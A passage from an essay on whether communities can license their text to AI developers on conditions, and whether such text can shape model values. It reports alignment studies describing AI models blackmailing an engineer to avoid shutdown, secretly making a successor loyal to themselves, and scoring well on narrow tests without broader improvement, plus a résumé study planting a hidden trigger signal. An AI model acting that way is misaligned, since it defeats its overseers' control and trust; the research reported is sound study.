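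Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), a user must accept the owner's licence before downloading and may not repost the data unless the licence allows it. Mozilla can close the account of a user who breaks the licence, and the user must then delete its copies, subject to the owner's licence. But Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) make the owner responsible for enforcement. Mozilla has no duty to monitor users or act on the owner's behalf, so a small community that finds a breach would have to pay its own lawyer.

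Licences on the platform can still contain drafting mistakes. Digital Divide Data's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026), a dataset of Luhya speech from Kenya, has a Creative Commons label that permits commercial use and redistribution, but the restrictions below the label allow only research and forbid redistribution without permission. A company accused of breaching those restrictions would cite the label in its defence.

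The Mozilla Foundation says that thousands of laboratories, journalists, researchers and companies use the platform's datasets, but does not name them. Rajab and colleagues name no commercial licensee for Esethu, and no company is publicly known to have provided a benefit under Nwulite Obodo. No lawsuit over a breach of these communities' terms is publicly known either, so the terms' legal strength has to be judged from general contract law.

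### Why access makes the terms stronger

The first advantage is proof. As with Ai2's original download page for Dolma, the community can show which terms a named company accepted.

The agreement can also cover material or conduct that copyright doesn't, such as the sound of Dholuo vowels or the use of a finished model for surveillance. Okorie and Omino explain that a data licence can also rest on contract, confidentiality, data-protection law or technical barriers. In the United States, federal copyright law may still preempt a bare promise not to copy.

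Controlled access also lets the community withhold new material, as Twitter did with Geofeedia. If a company breaks the agreement, the community can refuse it next year's recordings without going to court. A community that keeps adding dialects or subjects therefore has more power over companies than one with a single finished archive.

### Data that is already public, and people who never signed

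Controlled access can't withdraw data that is already public. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, although volunteers have validated only 30 of them. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces an openly licensed collection that also includes Dholuo. A company that dislikes the terms on the 51 hours from Maseno can use these two collections instead.

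Māori speakers have the same problem. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku criticised this as another case of colonisation, but its licence couldn't stop OpenAI from using audio that other people had put online.

A company that finds a leaked copy has not signed a contract either. The community can sue whoever leaked it for breach of contract, but any claim against the company must rest on copyright, confidentiality or privacy law.

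### Who speaks for a community?

Someone has to decide which uses are acceptable, and speakers of the same language may disagree. Te Hiku answers to five iwi, but Māori is the language of many others. A few representatives chose the licence for Dholuo, which has millions of speakers, some of whom might prefer a free Google product to a partnership with their university. Esethu's commercial agreement is between two organisations, and the eight speakers are not parties to it.

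One answer is to claim authority only over particular recordings. Under Kaituhi's rules, for example, uploaders remain the guardians of their own recordings, and all the contributors to the Maseno dataset agreed to its licence. Another answer is to appoint a representative. Under the *Terms of use* of Te Whata, a data platform for iwi, an authorised information manager acts for each iwi. A developer then knows whom to ask, but members of the iwi may still disagree with the manager's decisions.

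### Could small languages lose out?

A developer that wants to support 300 languages might not negotiate 300 agreements, and might leave out the languages with the hardest terms. Speakers of those languages would then have to use voice assistants and medical software in English. This is the most serious objection to controlled access, because it would harm the people the terms are meant to protect.

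Omino told Tarkowski that the communities do want to share, but that openness in its present form is harming them. The Nwulite Obodo drafters regard some of the extra work as useful, because a company that has to contact the speakers can no longer treat them as an anonymous source of data. Te Hiku built its own recogniser, which suggests that a community doesn't have to wait for a large company. But Te Hiku had decades of radio archives and public research funding, which few small language communities have.

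Communities may also withhold their data if they cannot set conditions on access. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The researchers did not release them because they had no suitable licence that would benefit the people who created the data. Controlled access gives developers more to work with when a community would otherwise keep its data private, but the objection remains strong when the community would otherwise publish openly.

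### The essays as a controlled collection

The care workers can't recall their 2,000 published essays, but they can control the next ones. Suppose they write 500 a year. They could publish a short summary of each for families who arrive through a search engine, and keep the full text behind a free login whose terms forbid AI training. Developers would need a separate agreement, which could work like this:

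1. Each author gives the association written permission to license her essay, and removes details that could identify a patient.
2. A committee of care workers, patients and relatives decides on each request. Patients need seats because they would suffer the harm from covert monitoring.
3. The developer accepts the existing clause on covert monitoring and promises not to share the essays. Each year it gives the association a list of its customers in the care sector.
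4. The association delivers new essays twice a year, and stops if the developer breaks the agreement. It makes small changes of wording in each developer's copy, so that it can trace a leak.

A developer that publishes its weights can't list all its customers, so it would have to keep this model on its own servers or do without the essays.

Mozilla Data Collective could host the collection and handle requests. But its rules bar personal data and protected health information without written approval, which is another reason to remove patients' details. The association would also have to opt out of the platform's default exclusivity to offer the essays elsewhere.

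| Test | Result for the new essays |
|---|---|
| Can a machine or a lawyer apply the condition? | Yes. A lawyer can apply the clause, and the committee can discuss hard cases with the developer before delivery. |
| Does it stay with the text? | Yes, as long as the developer keeps its promise not to share. A leaked copy may lose its terms. |
| Does it bind anyone in law? | Yes, the developer. A hospital is bound only by its own contract with the developer. |
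| Can anyone notice a breach? | Partly. The association knows who has the essays and which care companies use the model, but still depends on someone finding the microphone. |
| Is there a remedy? | Partly. The association can stop deliveries and sue for breach of contract, but the trained model keeps what it learned. |

The conditions on the old essays still fail at the same points as before, and a large developer can easily do without 500 new ones. A smaller company that builds software for care homes has more reason to sign, because it needs current writing about care. It is also more likely than a general chatbot company to have customers who want to monitor patients, so its signature would be worth more to the association.

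## Whether conditions on text give communities a say over model values

For the values demand to work, the association must attach it to the essays, a developer must want the essays enough to accept it, and the agreement or the text itself must then change how the model behaves. The association can attach the demand, and in the EU a rights reservation gives it some legal force. It is much less certain that a developer will need the essays, or that they will make any difference to the model.

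### Four million tokens in 15 trillion

The essays contain about four million tokens. Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, was trained on about 15 trillion, so the essays would make up about one part in 3.75 million of a dataset that size. If every token had an equal effect on a model's values, no association of this size could expect to influence them.

But some tokens affect a model more than others. A model probably learns how to talk about dementia care mostly from text about dementia care, and there may not be much of it. If the dataset held 400 million tokens of such text (an invented figure), the essays would make up 1 percent of it. Developers also give some text special treatment, for example by saving it for the last stage of training or using it in fine-tuning.

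### What chosen text does to a model

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, trained on about 550 billion tokens. The training data differed only in what it contained about AI systems. The researchers gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the AI would pursue its own ends against the wishes of the people it worked for. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

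The researchers generated thousands of articles, stories and other documents about AIs in situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios. They added these documents to the training data of two models, where they made up about 1 percent of the total. They generated no documents for the other 1,503 scenarios, to test whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

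| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time in the first set of scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as spreading ten times as many throughout.

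These models are small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use. After post-training, the model with the bad examples did better than the ordinary model, which is hard to explain. So nobody can yet predict a text's effect just from whether it describes good or bad conduct.

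The experiment is encouraging for people who hope text can shape values, but less so for the care workers, because even the smaller amount of text, 500 million tokens, was 125 times the length of their essays. The experiment's documents were also written to match the test, whereas the essays describe how people behave and don't discuss AI.

A second set of experiments used far less text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's models sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured its average rate of misconduct across three such tests.

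| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most efficient dataset was therefore smaller than the care workers' essays. In its examples, unlike in the tests, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude), combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

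A few million tokens can change a model's conduct, but Anthropic controlled everything about these tokens. It used them in fine-tuning, where they were not mixed with trillions of others. Claude wrote the advice and then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no added data. The care workers' essays would enter pretraining as they are, unless a developer decided to build a similar dataset from them.

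Even a developer that wants to instil certain values may not fully succeed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for another Anthropic team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues report, for example, that training on dilemmas like those in the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training was broader. Anthropic has proposed adding a training stage before fine-tuning to improve how models generalise from fine-tuning.

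The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues report which methods carried over and Lindsey describes how often such efforts fall short. The risk for the care workers is that a model learns to speak kindly about patients in chat but ignores their wishes when it draws up a care home's night schedule.

### The withdrawal problem

Suppose the care workers' association refuses to let developers train on its essays, and every developer complies. People will still ask chatbots how to look after a confused parent, and the models will answer from whatever text remains, including brochures from companies that sell monitoring equipment. By keeping its essays out of the models, the association will also have kept out its idea of good care. This is the withdrawal problem, in which a group that refuses training may leave the model to be shaped by other people's views.

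In Tice and colleagues' experiments, removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped, but adding good examples helped much more. If the same is true of care, people who could offer good examples lose their best means of influence when they refuse to let developers train on their writing.

A simulation in *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) also points to this conclusion. It modelled users withholding their ratings from a film recommender system. When half of the women did so, the system found 0.38 percent fewer of the films that the remaining women liked, but only 0.09 percent fewer for everyone else. When users under 18 withheld ratings, the effect on the remaining users under 18 was nine times the effect on everyone else. A strike often did the most harm to people who shared the strikers' tastes but kept providing ratings.

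These losses are all small, though, and a language model's answers about care depend on far more than one association's essays. If the essays are too few to improve a model noticeably, withholding them can't make it noticeably worse. The withdrawal problem is much more serious if a whole profession, or the speakers of a small language, refuse together. It is not an objection to an author who refuses because she thinks helping to build these models is wrong, whatever the effect on their values.

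### Refusing in order to bargain

A group can also refuse now in order to get better terms later. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines "data leverage" as the power people have because companies' technology depends on their data. A group can withhold its data in a data strike, supply harmful data, or give useful data to a competitor.

The film simulation gives some idea of how large a strike must be. Its main dataset had a million ratings from 6,040 users. When 30 percent of them withheld their ratings, the system lost 50.2 percent of the advantage that personalised recommendations have over ranking films by average rating. A strike by 37.5 percent of users reduced its accuracy to that of a 1999 method. With a dataset 20 times larger, the 30 percent strike removed only 37.0 percent of the advantage.

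These figures are too optimistic for authors. Much of the loss came from the strikers' own recommendations, because the system no longer had data on their tastes. An author who withholds an essay does not make a chatbot worse for herself in this way, so the better comparison is the effect on users who did not strike. They lost 25.4 percent of the benefit with the small dataset but only 4.2 percent with the large one. With the large dataset, 77 percent of users had to strike to cause them the same loss. Large datasets contain many people with similar tastes, and the web likewise contains many texts with similar content.

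Developers have already left out about 8 percent of their web text without a measurable loss of general ability in their models. To remove the same share of a 15-trillion-token dataset, 300,000 associations the size of the care workers' association would have to withhold their text.

Changing data takes far fewer people than withholding it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, trained a small language model to predict freelancers' skills from 25,000 résumés. To make the model predict a skill of its choice for any résumé with an unusual dash, a group put the dash after every 20 words in its own résumés and labelled them with that skill. This worked when the group controlled less than 0.5 percent of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. If the group could change the text but not the labels, it needed about 10 percent of the résumés that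 already had the chosen skill.

Their theory explains why such small groups can succeed. If the company trains the best possible classifier, the group's success rate S is at least:

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the share of ordinary documents that already contain the signal. Δ measures how much less likely the group's chosen label is than the most likely label in those documents, and is at most 1. If one ordinary document in 10,000 contains the signal, a group with 0.1 percent of the data succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, even when Δ is 1, because so few other documents contain the signal.

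The care workers could probably teach a model to continue an unusual phrase in their own words, because they would write both the phrase and what follows. But families don't use such phrases in their questions, and to change how a model answers an ordinary question about a frightened patient, the association would have to compete with everything else written on the subject. According to the theory, this is where a small group has the least power. Planting signals would also be a form of manipulation, and Vincent and colleagues warn that supplying deceptive data may be illegal.

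Any joint action also needs people to join and to carry out the plan well. Hardt and colleagues show that a self-interested person has reason to join only if S > c / (1 − γ), where S is the value of success to her, c is what she gives up by joining, and γ is the share of the benefit she would get without joining. A nurse who would get 90 percent of the benefit anyway should join only if success is worth more than ten times what she gives up. Better chatbots would help nurses who never joined, so γ is likely to be high. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that members who carry out the plan imperfectly also weaken the action, so organisers may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than a large one.

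Giving data to a competitor suits a small group best. *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) proposes this as an alternative to withholding data. A dataset that hardly matters to a large company may greatly improve a small company's product. The care workers could offer their essays to a start-up that makes software for care homes and agrees to a yearly review. This would give them some say over the start-up's model, but it would put pressure on the large developers only if those developers began to lose customers.

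Schrepel disputes Advocate General Szpunar's view that publishers can bargain from a strong position, and asks what each side can do if the talks fail. A party is in a strong position when it can walk away with little loss and the other side cannot. Szpunar did not compare the two sides in this way. Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in his opinion, 18 of them without a source, and notes that the opinion cites none of the five competition authorities that have studied dealings over news since 2020.

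The care workers meet half of this definition because they lose nothing if a developer declines their conditions. Families can still read the essays on the workers' website. But the developer also loses almost nothing, so the most likely outcome is no agreement.

### Asking people directly

Developers sometimes ask the public about model values even when there is no dispute over text. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. Staff then removed duplicates and turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution that could guide a model's training.

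The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained a small model on each version. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in nine social categories, such as age and disability, while the two models had similar abilities and political leanings. Anthropic did not release the public's version as a product, but in 2024 it added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

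A thousand strangers who had no text to withhold got one principle into a major commercial model. That is a modest result, but no group of authors is publicly known to have achieved as much by putting a condition on its text.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for changes and rejected or postponed others. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss principles for chatbots. These exercises reached people who had never published anything, but each company decided whom to ask, what to ask and which answers to use.

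The companies also keep final authority in their governing documents. Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for Claude, and says that people outside the company contributed to it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, observes that the document gives final authority to Anthropic's decision-making processes and ranks the company above the businesses and people who use Claude. Contributors have no right to stop Anthropic from changing the document.

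A developer can also take principles from a text without negotiating with its authors. Lambert notes in a lecture that Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. If Anthropic liked the care workers' ideas about consent, it could restate them in its own words without permission. The care workers would then influence the model's values without having a say over them.

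Legislation can bind a developer that would never sign an agreement. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. These laws set a minimum standard of conduct for every model they cover, whatever text it was trained on. A legislature can also impose values that many people would reject. For example, China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

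| Route | Whose views count | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing text for training | Authors whose text the developer selects | Nothing |
| A signed values demand | The association's | Whatever the agreement specifies |
| A public-input exercise | Those of the people it invites | Nothing, unless it promised to adopt the results |
| Legislation | Those of voters and of groups that lobby lawmakers | Obey or face penalties |

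A values demand can be more binding than a public-input exercise and more specific than most laws, but only if a developer signs. It is less representative than either, because bargaining through text gives power to people who have written a lot of useful text, and not to people who have usually written none, such as patients with dementia.

### Could the association tell whether a developer complied?

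The association could easily check whether the developer held the yearly review, supplied the promised information and replied to its comments. It would be much harder to tell whether the model treats care ethics any better afterwards.

Developers can measure some of a model's values on a large scale. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations and placed the values that Claude expressed on four axes, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. This is useful for comparing models, but an outside group doesn't have the conversations, and a warmer model is not necessarily better at respecting a patient's refusal to wash.

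The association could write its own test instead. Suppose it prepares 400 scenarios in which a model must choose between a patient's wishes and somebody else's convenience, and care workers and patients agree in advance on the acceptable answers. The developer runs the test on each new version of the model. If about half of the answers are acceptable, each version's rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and a change of about seven points between two versions is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting smaller changes would require more scenarios, or comparing the two versions' answers scenario by scenario.

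The developer must not see all the scenarios beforehand, because training on situations like those in a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem, as Kutasov and colleagues found. The association should also test what the model does, not only what it says it values. Even after training on the constitution, Claude models answered differently when researchers asked "what do you think" than when they asked what Claude thinks.

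No test of this kind would show that the essays caused an improvement. To show that, the developer would have to train the model twice, with and without the essays. This would take a great deal of computing, since each of Tice and colleagues' much smaller models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The association doesn't need this proof, because its demand concerns how the model behaves and the agreement doesn't need to specify what caused the behaviour.

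A workable demand would ask for a procedure:

> Before each major release, you will let us test the model on scenarios you have not seen. You will give us the full results. Within 60 days of our comments, you will tell us in writing what you will change and why.

A court could enforce every part of this, but the developer could comply fully by reading the comments and replying that it will change nothing. A stronger clause would require a minimum score, but few developers would let one supplier of text delay a release. The association would also have to defend its answer key against care workers who disagree with it.

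The association could therefore write its demand and partly check whether it is met, but a large developer is very unlikely to accept it. If the association mainly wants chatbots to treat patients well, it may achieve more by giving up the condition. It could turn the essays into a few million tokens of advice on hard cases, with reasons, and offer the dataset free to any developer that agrees to publish test results. Kutasov and colleagues' work suggests that a dataset of this size and kind can matter, though nobody has tried one based on care ethics. The developer would still decide whether to use the advice and how to rewrite it.
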